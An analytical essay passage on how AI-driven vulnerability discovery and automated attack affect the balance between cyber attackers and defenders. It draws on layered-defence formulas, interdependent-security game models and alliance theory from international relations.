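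Firefox's chief technology officer, Bobby Holley, was more hopeful. In The Next Web's *Mozilla patched 271 Firefox bugs found by Anthropic’s Mythos*, he called the defects "finite" and said defenders could "finally find them all". Schneier (2026), in *Claude Mythos Has Found 271 Zero-Days in Firefox*, agreed that the technology favours defenders, provided they can write patches and get them to users quickly. But Mozilla had already fixed 22 flaws found with an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, before Mythos found 271 more. A defender who seems to have found every flaw may therefore have found only those its current tool can detect.

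Garfinkel and Dafoe do not expect the pattern everywhere. One condition is that a defender who spends enough can cover every route of attack. Missile defence probably doesn't meet it, because interceptors would get in one another's way long before there were enough to cover the whole sky. If each interceptor has an 80% chance of stopping its missile, then on average two missiles out of ten get past ten interceptors, and twenty out of a hundred get past a hundred. Equal growth on both sides then favours the attacker at every level of spending.

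### Layers of defence

Most defenders use several layers of protection, so they don't depend on finding every flaw. A company's records may be behind a password, a firewall, restricted permissions and software that watches for intruders, and an attacker has to get past all of them. Lohn worked out simple mathematics for such layers in *Defense in Depth* (2019) and applied it to AI in *Defending Against Intelligent Attackers at Large Scales* (2025). Large automated attacks have mostly consisted of copies, so a worm that fails against a target once will usually fail every time, but AI agents might make each attempt different.

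Suppose a system has n layers, and each one fails to stop a given attempt with probability p. If the layers fail independently, an attempt gets past all of them with probability p^n. All of N independent attempts fail with probability (1 − p^n)^N, so the chance L of at least one break-in is

L = 1 − (1 − p^n)^N

Lohn illustrates this with weak layers that each fail 43% of the time. Against 50 attempts, three such layers leave a 98% chance of a break-in, but ten leave a chance of about 1%. When the chance of a break-in, L, is small, the number of attempts the system can withstand, N, is roughly L/p^n, so each extra layer multiplies N by 1/p, or about 2.3 here. Withstanding a million times as many attempts at the same risk takes 17 more layers. The defender could instead keep ten layers and cut each one's failure rate from 43% to about 11%.

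The formula is just as sensitive to increases in p. If better attack methods raised p from 43% to 60%, the chance of a break-in from 50 attempts against ten layers would rise from 1% to 26%. With p still at 43%, attackers would need about 1,400 attempts to reach 26%. A state team that makes a few dozen good attempts can therefore be more dangerous to a well-defended target than a thousand beginners.

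Layers can also work by delaying an attacker until somebody notices. Let τ be the time an attacker needs to get past one layer, and λ the rate at which the defender detects intruders. An attacker passes one layer unseen with probability e^(−λτ) and all n layers with probability e^(−λτn), which takes the place of p^n:

L = 1 − (1 − e^(−λτn))^N

If detection takes as long on average as passing one layer, λτ equals 1, and the chance that at least one of 50 attempts gets through ten layers is 0.2%. If AI speeds up both sides equally, λτ does not change, but each attacker can make more attempts per year. The defender needs two or three more layers to offset ten times as many attempts. The defender fares much worse if only the attackers speed up. If they halve τ and detection gets no faster, the chance for the same 50 attempts rises to 29%.

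Lohn doubts that attackers can speed up much at every step. Network scans are already automatic, attackers who send a deceptive email still have to wait for someone to open it, and using AI doesn't make a disk encrypt faster. Defenders can also add delays, for instance by requiring a person to approve risky actions, and many attackers already move slowly to avoid setting off alarms.

### Attackers who learn

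Both formulas assume that an attacker learns nothing from failure. Lohn's third model drops this assumption. An attacker keeps trying one layer until it breaks and then moves on to the next, and the broken layer stays open to that attacker. If each try succeeds with probability p, the attacker fails (1 − p)/p times on average before breaking a layer, so n layers take n(1 − p)/p failed tries. Each of these carries a probability d of detection, after which the defender removes the attacker and repairs everything. With N_A attackers, the chance of at least one break-in is

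L = 1 − (1 − (1 − d)^(n(1 − p)/p))^N_A

When p and d are small, one attacker's chance of getting all the way through is roughly e^(−nd/p). The expected number of break-ins is N_A times that. Requiring this number to be small and taking logarithms gives Lohn's condition for a viable defence:

nd/p − ln(N_A) > 1

In practice the left side should be well above 1, because at exactly 1 the chance of a break-in is still about 31%. Lohn's example has 100,000 attackers and 15 layers, with p and d both at 5%. The natural logarithm of 100,000 is about 11.5, so the left side is 3.5. The full formula gives 285 failed tries per attacker and a 4.4% chance that any attacker gets in. Doubling the number of attackers raises that chance to 8.6%, while doubling the number of layers cuts it to about two in a hundred million.

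These figures are too optimistic because the formula gives every attacker average luck. Some attackers will break a layer on the first or second try, and those are the ones most likely to escape detection. If luck varies, an attacker passes one layer unseen with probability p/(1 − (1 − p)(1 − d)), or 51% in the example, and all fifteen with a probability of about one in 22,000. Among 100,000 attackers, four or five should succeed, and the chance of at least one break-in is 99%. The defender needs about 22 layers to bring that chance below 5%.

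Lohn's general conclusion still holds after this correction, since the defender needs only about one more layer to offset each doubling of the number of attackers. But the correction changes the advice on where to spend money. In Lohn's version, doubling the number of layers, the detection rate or the number of tries each layer takes to break helps the defender about equally. With luck included, doubling the layers cuts the chance of a breach from 99% to 0.02%, while doubling the detection rate cuts it only to about 1%.

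### How different the attempts really are

Counting overlapping attempts as independent overstates the risk, possibly by a lot. Fifty identical attempts against three of Lohn's weak layers all succeed or all fail, so the chance of success is 8% instead of 98%. If the 100,000 attackers in the learning example had only 1,000 distinct methods, and everyone who used the same method succeeded or failed together, the chance of a break-in would fall from 99% to about 4%.

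Developers of the kernel, or core, of the Linux operating system say that people who hunt for flaws with AI often find the same ones. Willison (2026) quotes Willy Tarreau, who said that reports to the kernel's security list had grown from two or three a week to between five and ten a day in about two years. He said that most were correct, and that different people reporting the same bug, which had never happened before, was now a daily occurrence. In TechRadar's *'Almost entirely unmanageable'*, the kernel's lead developer, Linus Torvalds, complained of "different people finding the same things with the same tools". According to the kernel's new documentation, quoted in Slashdot's *Linus Torvalds*, they often find them on the same day.

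Simecek, Babayeva and colleagues (2026) measured the overlap between different models' findings in *HoF-Bench*. They gave ten small, cheap models the source files that contained 95 known vulnerabilities, and ran each model four times. All ten models found 21 of the vulnerabilities, and all 40 runs missed another 11. If each model had found vulnerabilities independently at its overall success rate, fewer than one would be expected in each group. Difficulty explains much of the pattern. Of the 21 vulnerabilities that every model found, 18 were in programs written in JavaScript or PHP, while nine of the 11 that every model missed were in C. Using different models helped slightly, with one run from each of the four best models finding 68 vulnerabilities on average, compared with 65 for four runs of the best model.

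A study by the security company Echo seems to point the other way. *AI vulnerability models find almost no common flaws* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that three leading models searched the same three open-source projects and found 121 distinct potential issues. Only one issue appeared in all three models' results, and 100 appeared in just one model's. But HoF-Bench uses confirmed vulnerabilities and directs each model to the right files, while Echo counted every potential issue that passed its checks. Some of those may be harmless, which would make the overlap look smaller than it is for flaws attackers can use.

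Tal, Kloos and colleagues (2026), in *Snyk VulnBench JS 1.0*, found that repeated runs overlapped much more on some findings than on others. They ran five configurations of Claude models five times each on small JavaScript programs and compared the findings with those of a scanner made by their own company, Snyk. Of the 158 findings that matched the scanner's, 134 appeared in all five runs. Of the 161 other findings, 80 appeared in only one run.

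Overlap therefore seems to be high for familiar flaws and lower for obscure ones. If so, treating attempts as independent is most misleading for neglected software, where good tools find much the same flaws. It is more reasonable for software whose makers have already removed the familiar flaws, but many attackers may have no chance against such software. In *Benchmarking Mythos-Linked Bug Rediscovery* (2026), GPT-5.5 found two of six target flaws associated with Mythos, Claude Opus 4.7 found one and Kimi K2 found none, even though the models were told which file to examine, so a thousand more attackers using Kimi K2 might add nothing to the risk.

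The defence also benefits when attackers and defenders find the same flaws, because defenders patch the flaws they find. Garfinkel and Dafoe suggested that automated tools might increase this overlap, and Torvalds now describes the bugs that AI tools detect as "pretty much by definition not secret".

Attackers have also used very few of the flaws AI has uncovered, according to July research reported by Poireault (2026) in *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild*. A model that counts every discovery as an attack would therefore greatly overstate the danger. The gap between discovery and exploitation may be shrinking. Woollacott (2026), in *Vulnerability disclosures are rocketing, but AI is changing the types of flaw*, reported that by October Google had found that the number of exploitations had nearly doubled. It is hard to tell how much of any such rise is due to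 AI, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) warns that better detection can also make attacks look more frequent.

### Layers that fail together

Layers can also overlap, so treating them as independent overstates the defender's security. A stolen administrator's password may open the firewall, the file server and the backup system at once. Lohn's 2019 paper accounts for this by multiplying the chance of failure by a factor f for each layer after the first, which changes the chance that all n layers fail from p^n to f^(n−1) × p^n. If f is 1.5, a layer that would normally fail 43% of the time fails about 65% of the time once the layers before it have failed. With ten such layers and 50 attempts, the chance of a break-in is 34% instead of 1%.

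Lohn uses a similar factor, g, for overlap among attackers, and finds that it helps the defender more than overlap among layers hurts. This is partly because of how the formula is written. It applies g once for each extra attacker and f once for each extra layer, and there are usually many more attackers than layers. The treatment of g is also very rough, since setting it at 1.09 with three weak layers and 50 attempts produces a negative probability. These formulas can't show whether the two kinds of overlap cancel out for a real organisation, because that depends on its systems and attackers.

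### What attackers share and what defenders repair

Lohn assumes that each attacker has to break every layer alone, reasoning that sharing discoveries widely could alert the defender. If attackers do share, the model understates the danger. In the learning example that includes luck, a newcomer who inherits ways past ten of the fifteen layers has one chance in 28 of getting through, compared with one in 22,000 without help. AI agents working for one attacker can share everything they learn with each other.

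Sharing can even remove the defender's main advantage, which is that a few extra layers offset a huge number of attackers. In another part of the 2019 paper, Lohn considers a defender who repairs layers while many attackers break them, and in effect a layer that one attacker breaks is broken for all. The defender then needs

n > N × (time to fix) / (time to break)

If fixing a layer takes as long as breaking one, a defender needs more layers than there are attackers, so a thousand attackers would require more than a thousand layers. Lohn calls this strategy "untenable" for organisations that face many threats, unless they can greatly slow attackers and repair layers quickly.

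Attackers may not need to cooperate. Schneier (2026), in *AIs Compress Exploit Timeline*, quotes a developer whose AI agents could find a flaw from a rough idea of it, before a public patch existed. Volunteers who maintain open-source software often discuss a flaw privately while they prepare the fix, and a careless remark during that time could now be enough for an attacker to find it.

When a company resets a stolen password or patches a program, it shuts out everyone who relied on that weakness, including attackers it never noticed. Lohn leaves out this effect and so overstates the risk. The more widely attackers share a method, the sooner somebody is likely to expose it. If a hundred attackers each use the same stolen password once, with a 5% risk of detection each time, the chance that all of them go unnoticed is 0.6%. Those who used the password before it was reset may still have taken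 what they wanted.

*Dynamic Attack Surfaces* (Cosandal, Etcibasi and colleagues, 2026) models this race between spread and repair. Attackers who work on a flaw attract others to it, and each leaves after using it. The defender has to discover the flaw, and the patch then waits in a queue behind other patches. The expected number of attacks per flaw stays finite only if the growth rate of the number of attackers is lower than both the discovery rate and the effective patching rate, which is patching capacity minus the rate at which new flaws appear.

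In a numerical example from Cosandal and colleagues, the number of attackers grows at a rate of 0.15, discovery runs at 0.25 and effective patching at 0.20, and each flaw is attacked 34 times on average. They then let AI double the rate at which attackers arrive, along with the defender's rates of discovery and patching. The number of attackers now grows at 0.55, which exceeds the discovery rate of 0.50, so the expected number of attacks becomes infinite. Most flaws would still attract a limited number of attacks, but a few would stay hidden for so long, and attract so many, that the average has no limit.

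This result seems to contradict Garfinkel and Dafoe, who argue that more investment on both sides eventually helps the defender, but it depends on attackers arriving twice as fast and leaving no sooner. If AI also let each attacker use the flaw and move on twice as fast, growth would be 0.30, and the same formula would give about 6.6 attacks per flaw, compared with the original 34. Cosandal and colleagues also consider a version in which interest in a flaw fades, so the number of attackers can't grow forever. Their warning about bottlenecks is more robust than the infinite average, because extra patching capacity does little for a defender who discovers flaws too slowly.

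In a 2026 campaign, one attacker used hundreds of AI agents to exploit newly disclosed flaws in PaperCut, a program for managing printers. The agents first broke into a system within four hours, so a defender who repaired the flaws the next day could still have been too late. The attacker compromised at least 440 systems in 48 countries.

### Room for more layers

All of Lohn's encouraging results require a defender who can add layers or improve the existing ones. The 2019 paper models the cost of doing this by giving each layer a price that rises steeply as its failure rate approaches that of the best product available. Lohn finds that a moderate number of medium-strength layers is usually the best value. If the best product fails 5% of the time, the best layers to buy under Lohn's price formula are those that fail about 40% of the time, whatever the budget. A defender with ten such layers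 could offset a millionfold increase in independent attempts by expanding to 27, which would cost 2.7 times as much as the original ten.

That would be well worth doing, but few organisations could find 27 layers that work independently, and many of the trailing organisations described earlier couldn't afford ten. Extra layers also slow down ordinary work and produce alerts that somebody has to read. Lohn hopes AI will help with the alerts, but the kernel's security list received so many reports, most of them correct, that Tarreau and the other developers had to bring in more maintainers.

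Some systems have little room for layers of defence. Lohn gives the example of an internet-facing web service, which may have only a specialised firewall and a check on user input. Two layers would each have to fail no more than 1.4% of the time to hold the overall risk from 50 independent attempts to 1%. The service's owner has to rely mainly on finding and fixing its flaws before attackers do.

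## Defenders whose safety depends on one another

A company can fix every flaw in its own systems and still lose its data when an intruder gets in through a supplier. Economists call this interdependent security, meaning that each actor's risk depends on how well the others protect themselves. Firms tend to spend too little on protection that stops intruders from spreading, because other firms benefit without paying for it. They tend to spend too much on protection that only diverts attackers to other firms, an effect known as displacement, because those firms bear the harm. The right amount here is the one that minimises the total of losses and security costs across all defenders.

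### Airlines that exchange luggage

*Interdependent Security* (Kunreuther and Heal, 2002) examines a case of too little protection. An airline can screen the bags its own passengers check in, but a bomb may still arrive in a bag transferred from another airline. The bomb that destroyed Pan Am flight 103 in 1988 was in a transferred bag.

The basic model has two identical airlines. Screening costs c and removes the risk from the bags an airline checks in itself. Without screening, the airline has a probability p of losing L to a bomb in one of those bags. It also has a probability q of passing a bomb to the other airline, whose own screening is no help against it. A second bomb adds nothing to the loss. Kunreuther and Heal set p at 0.1, q at 0.2, L at 1,000 and c at 95, in any unit of money. One airline's expected costs are then:

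| | Other airline screens | Other airline does not |
|---|---|---|
| This airline screens | c = 95 | c + qL = 295 |
| This airline does not | pL = 100 | pL + (1 − p)qL = 280 |

Screening saves an airline 5 if the other airline also screens, but adds 15 to its costs if the other doesn't, because it pays for screening and may still lose a plane. The model therefore has two Nash equilibria, which are outcomes where neither airline would gain by changing its decision alone. Either both screen, at a cost of 95 each, or neither does, at 280 each.

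Screening is worth pL, or 100, to an airline that faces no outside risk. If the other airline doesn't screen, it is worth only pL(1 − q), or 80, since one time in five a bomb from outside would have caused the loss anyway. Both airlines screen if the cost is below 80, and neither does if it is above 100. Both equilibria exist if

pL(1 − q) < c < pL

One passage in the paper reverses these limits, giving a range that no cost can fall in, but a later passage gives them correctly. Even when screening costs more than 100, the airlines may end up worse off than they could be. At a cost of 150, each would be better off if both screened than if neither did, but each saves at least 50 by not screening, whatever the other does.

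The example works only if q is the overall chance that a bomb arrives from the other airline. Kunreuther and Heal also describe q as the chance that a dangerous bag, once accepted, moves on to the other airline. On that reading, the outside risk would be p × q, or 2%. Screening would then be worth at least 98 whatever the other airline did, so both airlines would buy it at 95. The bad equilibrium therefore arises only if the outside risk is large compared with the airline's own.

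With n airlines that transfer bags to one another at random, an airline that screens while no other does expects an outside loss of

X = {1 − [1 − q/(n − 1)]^(n − 1)} × L

For ten airlines, this loss is about 183. The paper gives 18.4, apparently because of a misplaced decimal point, since its threshold of 81.6 requires a loss of about 184. The correct threshold is 81.7. If screening costs 95, an airline will screen when at least seven of the other nine do, so if seven airlines start screening, the last three will follow.

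### Computers on a shared network

A bag can destroy only one plane, but a hacker who breaks into one computer can often go on to every other computer on its network, including the protected ones. Kunreuther and Heal changed the model accordingly. If m of the other computers are unprotected, protection is now worth pL(1 − q)^m to an owner. With the same p, q and L, the following table shows what protection is worth to one member of a group when no other member has it:

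| Members | Airlines | Computers on one network |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 80 | 80 |
| 5 | 81.5 | 41 |
| 10 | 81.7 | 13.4 |
| 20 | 81.8 | 1.4 |

Kunreuther and Heal concluded that, on such a network, unless protection was free, no owner could be sure it was worth buying without knowing what the others would do. This is strictly true only in the limit of infinitely many computers. With ten computers, a measure that costs 10 is still worth buying whatever the others do. In the journal version, *Interdependent Security* (2003), they wrote more cautiously that in some situations the incentive to buy protection approaches zero as the number of unprotected agents increases.

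Full protection remains an equilibrium at any cost below 100, but it is fragile. If protection costs 95, a single unprotected computer cuts its value to 80 for all the other owners, who then have no reason to keep paying. Barriers inside the network reduce this problem. Kunreuther and Heal compare this to apartment buildings, where a serious fire usually damages only the nearest floors. If an intruder can reach a computer from only three others, protecting it is worth at least 51, compared with 13.4 when all nine are a threat.

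Protection in this model does nothing against infections from inside the network. *Coordination in Network Security Games* (Lelarge, 2012) compares protection that blocks such infections completely with protection that only makes them less likely. Its numerical examples use a large random network in which each computer has ten neighbours on average. An unprotected computer has a 1% chance of being infected directly and a 50% chance of being infected by each infected neighbour.

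If protection blocks everything, owners have less reason to buy it as more of the others do. Solving Lelarge's equations shows that protection cuts an owner's risk by 99 percentage points when nobody else has it, 89 points when half the others do, and only 2 points when 90% do. Some owners will therefore rely on others' protection instead of buying their own, much as people skip a vaccination when nearly everyone around them has had it.

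With weaker protection, which leaves a 10% chance of infection from each infected neighbour, the incentive to buy instead rises at first as more of the others are protected. The same equations give a benefit of 36 points when nobody else is protected and about 54 when 85% are, after which the benefit falls sharply. If this protection costs 40% of the possible loss, it is not worth buying until about a quarter of the others have it. Most real security products probably give this weaker kind of protection, so a poorly protected network may stay that way even when all its owners would gain if everyone improved their protection.

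### Total effort, weakest link and best shot

Safety also depends on how different people's efforts combine. In *System Reliability and Free Riding*, Varian distinguishes three cases, using city walls as an illustration. In the total effort case, safety depends on the sum of the builders' efforts on a single wall. In the weakest link case, it depends on the wall's lowest point. In the best shot case, the city has several walls and safety depends only on the highest one.

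In computer security, volunteers reviewing the same program are an example of total effort, because every hour of work adds to the chance of catching a flaw. An office network may be a weakest-link system, only as safe as its worst-maintained computer. Fixing a flaw in a widely used program is a best-shot problem, because one good patch serves every user and inferior ones add nothing.

Suppose that x units of effort keep a system safe with probability 1 − e^(−x), that ten firms each gain $10 million if it stays safe, and that a unit of effort costs $1 million. A firm acting in its own interest stops at 2.3 units, which give a 90% chance of safety, because further effort would cost it more than it gained. Under total effort or best shot, one firm can supply all 2.3 units while the other nine do nothing. But safety is worth $100 million to the ten firms together, so the group would do best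 with 4.6 units, which give a 99% chance of safety.

Under weakest link, all ten firms have to supply every extra unit. The best level for the group is the same 90% that each firm would choose for itself. Identical firms can reach it without help if each expects the others to do so too. But if one firm has higher costs, at $5 million a unit, it stops at 50% safety and the others have no reason to do more, although 86% would be best for the group. Varian concludes that adding people tends to make a total-effort system more reliable and a weakest-link system less reliable. A larger group is more likely to include both somebody very good at the work and somebody very bad at it.

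When defenders use AI to find and patch flaws, each stage can be a different case. Searching for flaws is a total-effort case if each search turns up something new, and closer to a best-shot case if the best tool finds nearly everything the others do. In the HoF-Bench tests, combining different models added little, which suggests that searching is closer to best shot, at least for known flaws. Writing the patch is also a best-shot case. Installing it is a weakest-link case wherever an intruder can spread from one unpatched machine to the rest.

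Cheaper tools will therefore help much more at some stages than at others. In the example, suppose AI cuts the cost of a unit of effort to $100,000 for every firm except the expensive one. Best-shot safety rises from 90% to 99%, while weakest-link safety stays at 50%. Cutting only the expensive firm's cost, from $5 million to $2 million, would raise weakest-link safety to 80%. So for installing patches, a mediocre tool that the worst-run organisations will use may improve safety more than an excellent tool for the best-run ones.

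### Attackers who look for the weakest target

None of these models includes an attacker who looks at the defences before choosing a target. Kunreuther and Heal illustrate the effect of such an attacker with a burglar alarm advertised by a sign outside. If a burglar picks one of ten identical houses at random, each has a 10% chance of a break-in. If one house advertises an alarm, the burglar avoids it, and the risk to each of the other nine rises to about 11%.

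A hidden alarm has the opposite effect. Burglars cannot tell which houses have one, so they run a greater risk at every house. Kunreuther and Heal cite Ian Ayres and Steven Levitt's study of Lojack, a concealed device for tracking stolen cars. In high-crime areas, the benefit to society of one more device was up to 15 times its cost, but the people who installed the devices received less than a tenth of the benefit. Computer defences include both types. Anyone who scans a server may be able to tell whether its owner has patched it, whereas monitoring that an intruder cannot detect works more like Lojack.

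*Multidefender Security Games* (Lou, Smith and Vorobeychik, 2015) examines how far displacement can drive up spending. In its simplest model, an attacker sees how likely each target is to be protected and strikes the least protected one, choosing at random if several are tied. Suppose ten firms each stand to lose $1 million, and full protection costs a firm $200,000. If each has a 50% chance of being protected, each expects to lose $50,000. A firm that spends another $2,000 to raise its chance to 51% avoids attack. The other firms then do the same, and the race ends only when all ten have full protection.

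Together the firms now spend $2 million to prevent a single loss of $1 million. As a group, they would have done better to buy nothing and accept the loss. Fifty firms would spend $10 million to prevent the same $1 million loss.

Owners with many targets are a little more restrained. If each firm has ten sites, full protection costs it $2 million, which is more than it could lose, and no stable outcome exists. In the closest approximation to a stable outcome, firms protect every site with probability 50%. Lou and colleagues also found that if targets suffer some loss even when nobody attacks them, the ratio of actual to ideal cost no longer grows without limit as firms are added. The amount of money wasted still keeps growing, but the ratio stays bounded because each new firm adds the same background loss to both totals.

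Lou and colleagues then linked the targets, so that a successful attack could spread along each link with a fixed probability. Protecting a target now made an attack less likely to spread to other defenders, but also pushed the attacker towards them. The tests used three artificial networks of 64 targets: a square grid, a random network, and a network in which a few targets have a great many links. The number of owners ranged from one to 64.

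When the chance of spread was between 10% and 30%, more owners generally meant more overprotection. On the grid with a 10% chance of spread, the best policy was to protect nothing, but 64 separate owners protected everything.

When infections were likely to spread between targets, a moderate number of owners did worst. The targets most worth protecting were often central ones on the borders between owners, and each owner left them to its neighbours. An owner of several targets also gains little from driving an attacker away from one if the attacker then strikes another nearby. When every target had its own owner, this reason to hold back disappeared, and investment came much closer to the best level. Owners still ignored the infections they could have spared others, but they invested more to avoid being the weakest target, which made up for much of that neglect.

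When parts of three real power networks were divided among many owners, overprotection was a more common error than underprotection, even if attacks spread fairly easily. With fewer owners, the results were mostly close to the optimum.

These results depend on a single attacker who sees every defence and strikes one target. The equilibria for linked targets are also approximate, because Lou and colleagues found them with a search procedure. For the random network and the one with a few highly connected targets, they used software that divided the targets among owners to minimise links between owners. Organisations that share suppliers and software probably have more links between them, so the tests may understate how often defenders protect themselves too little.

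### Which effect is stronger

*Protecting shared information in networks* (De Witte, Frasca and colleagues, 2019) derived a formula for the balance between the two effects. In its model, each of n firms owns one confidential document, and copies spread along the links between firms, so that each firm ends up holding D documents on average. An attacker then tries to break into one firm and, if successful, takes all the documents there. Before the attack, each firm chooses the probability q that its defences will hold, at a cost of αq²/2, and cares only about its own document.

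The best choice for the group is q = D/(αn). If the attacker picks a firm at random, each firm chooses only 1/(αn), because it ignores the other documents it holds. If the attacker can aim, each firm chooses

q = [(n − D)D + ω] / [(n − D)D + αnω]

where ω measures how costly it is for the attacker to concentrate on particular firms. The formula applies to networks that look the same from every firm's position. With ten firms, and α and ω both set at 1, the results are:

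| Documents held by each firm | Best for the group | Firms' choice, random attack | Firms' choice, aimed attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% | 53% |
| 2 | 20% | 10% | 65% |
| 5 | 50% | 10% | 74% |
| 8 | 80% | 10% | 65% |
| 10 | 100% | 10% | 10% |

When an attacker can choose its target, firms protect themselves too much if each holds fewer than about seven of the ten documents, and too little if each holds more. When every firm holds every document, diverting the attacker to another firm no longer saves a firm's own document, so firms have no reason to compete over protection. They underprotect most severely in this case, which is also when one break-in does the most damage.

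How hard it is for the attacker to aim matters as much as the links. If ω is 10 instead of 1 and each firm holds five documents, firms choose 28%, well below the ideal of 50%. *Network Security and Contagion* (Acemoglu, Malekian and Ozdaglar, 2013) found a similar condition in a model where an infection spreads between unprotected computers. In networks where all positions are alike, owners overprotect if the attacker can aim easily, and underprotect if aiming is hard enough.

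Acemoglu and colleagues also showed that some owners can overprotect even when the attacker doesn't choose its target. In their example, a central computer is linked to four others, and an attack strikes one of the five at random. The ideal is to protect the centre fully, which stops any spread, and the others only lightly. But in one equilibrium, the centre's owner does little and the other four protect themselves fully. Expected infections are then 0.16, compared with 0.64 in the ideal case, but the owners spend about three times as much, which leaves the group worse off overall despite having fewer infections.

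Together, the models suggest that displacement dominates when attackers can see which targets are weak, care little which one they hit, must choose among them, and cannot easily spread from one to the next. Contagion dominates when attacks arrive roughly at random, or when one break-in exposes nearly everyone.

### What cheap automated attack changes

AI agents can scan thousands of organisations and pick out the weak ones. This makes attacks easier to aim, which increases displacement, the shift of attacks from well-protected organisations to weaker ones. In de Witte and colleagues' formula, ω represents the difficulty of aiming. With five documents per firm, cutting ω from 10 to 1 raises protection from 28% to 74%, which takes it from too little to too much.

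But automation also reduces the attacker's need to choose among targets. In the example based on Lou and colleagues' simplest model, ten firms spend $2 million to prevent one loss of $1 million, which is wasteful for the group. If the attacker can strike all ten firms, the same $2 million prevents $10 million of losses, so the group should buy full protection. The spending breaks even if the attacker can strike two firms.

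For ordinary criminal attacks, abundant hacking labour seems likely to matter more than better targeting. The attacker behind the PaperCut campaign, for example, had little need to prefer one victim to another. Displacement should remain strong where something other than hacking labour is scarce, for instance if a gang can negotiate only a few large ransoms at a time. Displacement was never very important for a state that wants one particular ministry's files, because no other target will do.

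Cheaper attacks can make defenders more or less likely to protect themselves, depending on how many share a network. Suppose that in Kunreuther and Heal's model, cheaper attacks double both p, the chance of a direct breach, and q, the chance of infection from another computer, to 0.2 and 0.4. With two computers, the value of protecting one while the other is unprotected rises from 80 to 120. If protection costs 95, both owners now buy it, and the pair is safer than before. With ten computers, the value of protecting one while the other nine are unprotected falls from 13.4 to 2, so each owner has almost no reason to act first.

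Members of the larger group also have more to gain from acting together, because protection is worth 200 to each of them if all the others have it. Cheaper defence could help, but in a group of ten that starts with no protection, the cost would have to fall below 2 before owners would buy it regardless of what the others did. Otherwise the group needs a way to coordinate, such as a tax, a standard or a coalition.

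Lou and colleagues found that the owners of tightly linked systems came close to the right level of protection when there were many of them, partly because each wanted to avoid being the attacker's single target. This result may also fail if attacks become easy to launch. When attackers can strike everyone, owners no longer have that reason to protect themselves, but infections still spread between them, so they could end up underprotected. This is an inference from how the model works, as Lou and colleagues did not test many simultaneous attacks.

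Adding up the results for each pair of attacker and defender can count an attack as stopped when a firm's defences only diverted it to another target. It can also leave out the infections that those defences prevent elsewhere. As attacks get cheaper, the first error becomes less likely and the second more likely.

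## Rival states, alliances and arms

The firms in these models can only choose how well to protect themselves. States can also attack together or go to war on another state's behalf, so the balance between two states may matter less than what a third does. For example, a country that would lose to its neighbour may be safe because others would defend it.

### Beliefs about the balance and the choice of allies

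The political scientist Kenneth Waltz argued that a world of several great powers is prone to two opposite errors. A state may follow a reckless ally into war because it could not survive the ally's defeat, or it may leave other states to stop an aggressor. Christensen and Snyder (1990), in *Chain Gangs and Passed Bucks*, call these errors chain-ganging and buck-passing. They objected that a theory that can account for any policy and its opposite cannot explain a particular state's choices. To predict which error states will make, they drew on Jervis's work and added whether leaders believe offence or defence has the advantage.

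Leaders who expect conquest to be quick and easy fear that an ally under attack will be defeated within weeks, so they commit themselves in advance and fight at full strength from the first day. Leaders who expect conquest to be slow think they can safely wait. They believe that the ally will probably hold out alone, and that even a victorious aggressor will be too exhausted to threaten those who stayed out.

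Before 1914, European leaders expected quick victories. German planners thought France would easily overrun their western defences if most of the German army went east, so they planned to defeat France first, even in a war that began in the Balkans. This left fewer troops facing Russia and made Germany more dependent on Austria-Hungary, so it had to run greater risks for its ally. France also accepted greater risks for its ally, Russia, which had given it only lukewarm support in a crisis over Morocco in 1911. French leaders came to fear being abandoned more than being dragged into a Balkan war. Raymond Poincaré told the Russian ambassador that if Russia went to war, France would too. Some French officials hoped that a war would start in the Balkans, because Russia would then be sure to take part.

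By the late 1930s, leaders remembered the trenches and expected any attack to stall. Stalin declared in March 1939 that the Soviet Union would not fight other countries' battles. According to a biographer whom Christensen and Snyder quote, he expected Britain and France to hold their ground for a long time. France adopted a defensive strategy that left much of the burden of fighting Germany to Britain, and Hitler could attack isolated targets one at a time.

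Leaders' beliefs about the offence-defence balance before the two world wars were, in Christensen and Snyder's words, "almost exactly wrong". Defence had the advantage in 1914, and conditions in the late 1930s were much better for attackers. They suggest that leaders relied too heavily on lessons from the previous major war, or that generals, who tend to prefer attack, had more influence before 1914 than in the 1930s.

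Two cases can't rule out every other explanation, but Christensen and Snyder answer some of them well. Ideological distrust doesn't explain why France and the Soviet Union failed to ally in the 1930s, since republican France had allied with tsarist Russia. The lack of a common border between Germany and the Soviet Union doesn't explain it either, because Stalin still stayed out after he acquired one in September 1939. The idea that leaders avoided tight alliances because they blamed them for the First World War is harder to dismiss. Christensen and Snyder found little evidence for it, but admit it was not a major focus of their research.

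Buck-passing can lead to conquests that an alliance would have prevented. Suppose an aggressor has forces of 10, each of its three neighbours has 6, and a defender can hold off forces up to 1.5 times its own. The aggressor can beat any one neighbour, which can hold off only 9, but two together could hold off 18. If the neighbours wrongly believe that a defender can hold off twice its own forces, each expects the others to survive alone. Nobody helps, and the aggressor defeats all three in turn. Comparing the aggressor with each neighbour separately and adding up the results correctly predicts these three conquests, but it would have predicted the same three if the neighbours had allied and lost nothing.

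Stephen Van Evera, in *Offense, Defense, and the Causes of War* (1998), treated alliances as part of the balance. He counted defensive alliances and the readiness of neutral states to oppose an aggressor among the things that make conquest difficult, along with technology and geography. This probably gives better forecasts of who will conquer whom, but a balance that already includes alliances can't also explain them, which is what Christensen and Snyder want it to do. For a society-wide estimate, it seems clearer to work out first how hard it would be to attack within each pair, and then ask who would join in.

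Ted Hopf's *Polarity, the Offense-Defense Balance, and War* (1991) examined whether the number of great powers matters as much as Waltz thought. Hopf studied Europe from 1495 to 1559, when the system changed from several great powers to two. The amount of war stayed about the same, which Hopf attributed to an offence-defence balance that had also changed little. The case is good evidence that having only two great powers doesn't guarantee peace, but weaker evidence that the balance explains war, because many other factors that barely changed could also explain the steady amount of war.

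### Alliances that can last

Jackson and Nei (2014), in *Networks of Military Alliances, Wars, and International Trade*, worked out which patterns of alliances could survive if every state looked after its own interests. Each state has a fixed military strength. A group of attackers wins if its combined strength is more than γ times that of the defenders, so a γ above 1 means that defence has the advantage. Any state can attack together with some or all of its allies, and the target's remaining allies defend it. A network of alliances is stable if it meets three conditions:

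- No group of attackers can conquer any state.
- No two unallied states could form an alliance that would let them, with their allies, conquer somebody.
- Every alliance serves a purpose, in that a state which dropped one would be open to conquest. Alliances cost something to maintain, so states drop those they don't need.

Jackson and Nei proved that with three or more states, no network that contains even one alliance meets all three conditions. A world without alliances meets them only if every state could hold off any two others together. If the strengths of allies simply add up, this requires

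Mⱼ + Mₖ ≤ γ × Mᵢ

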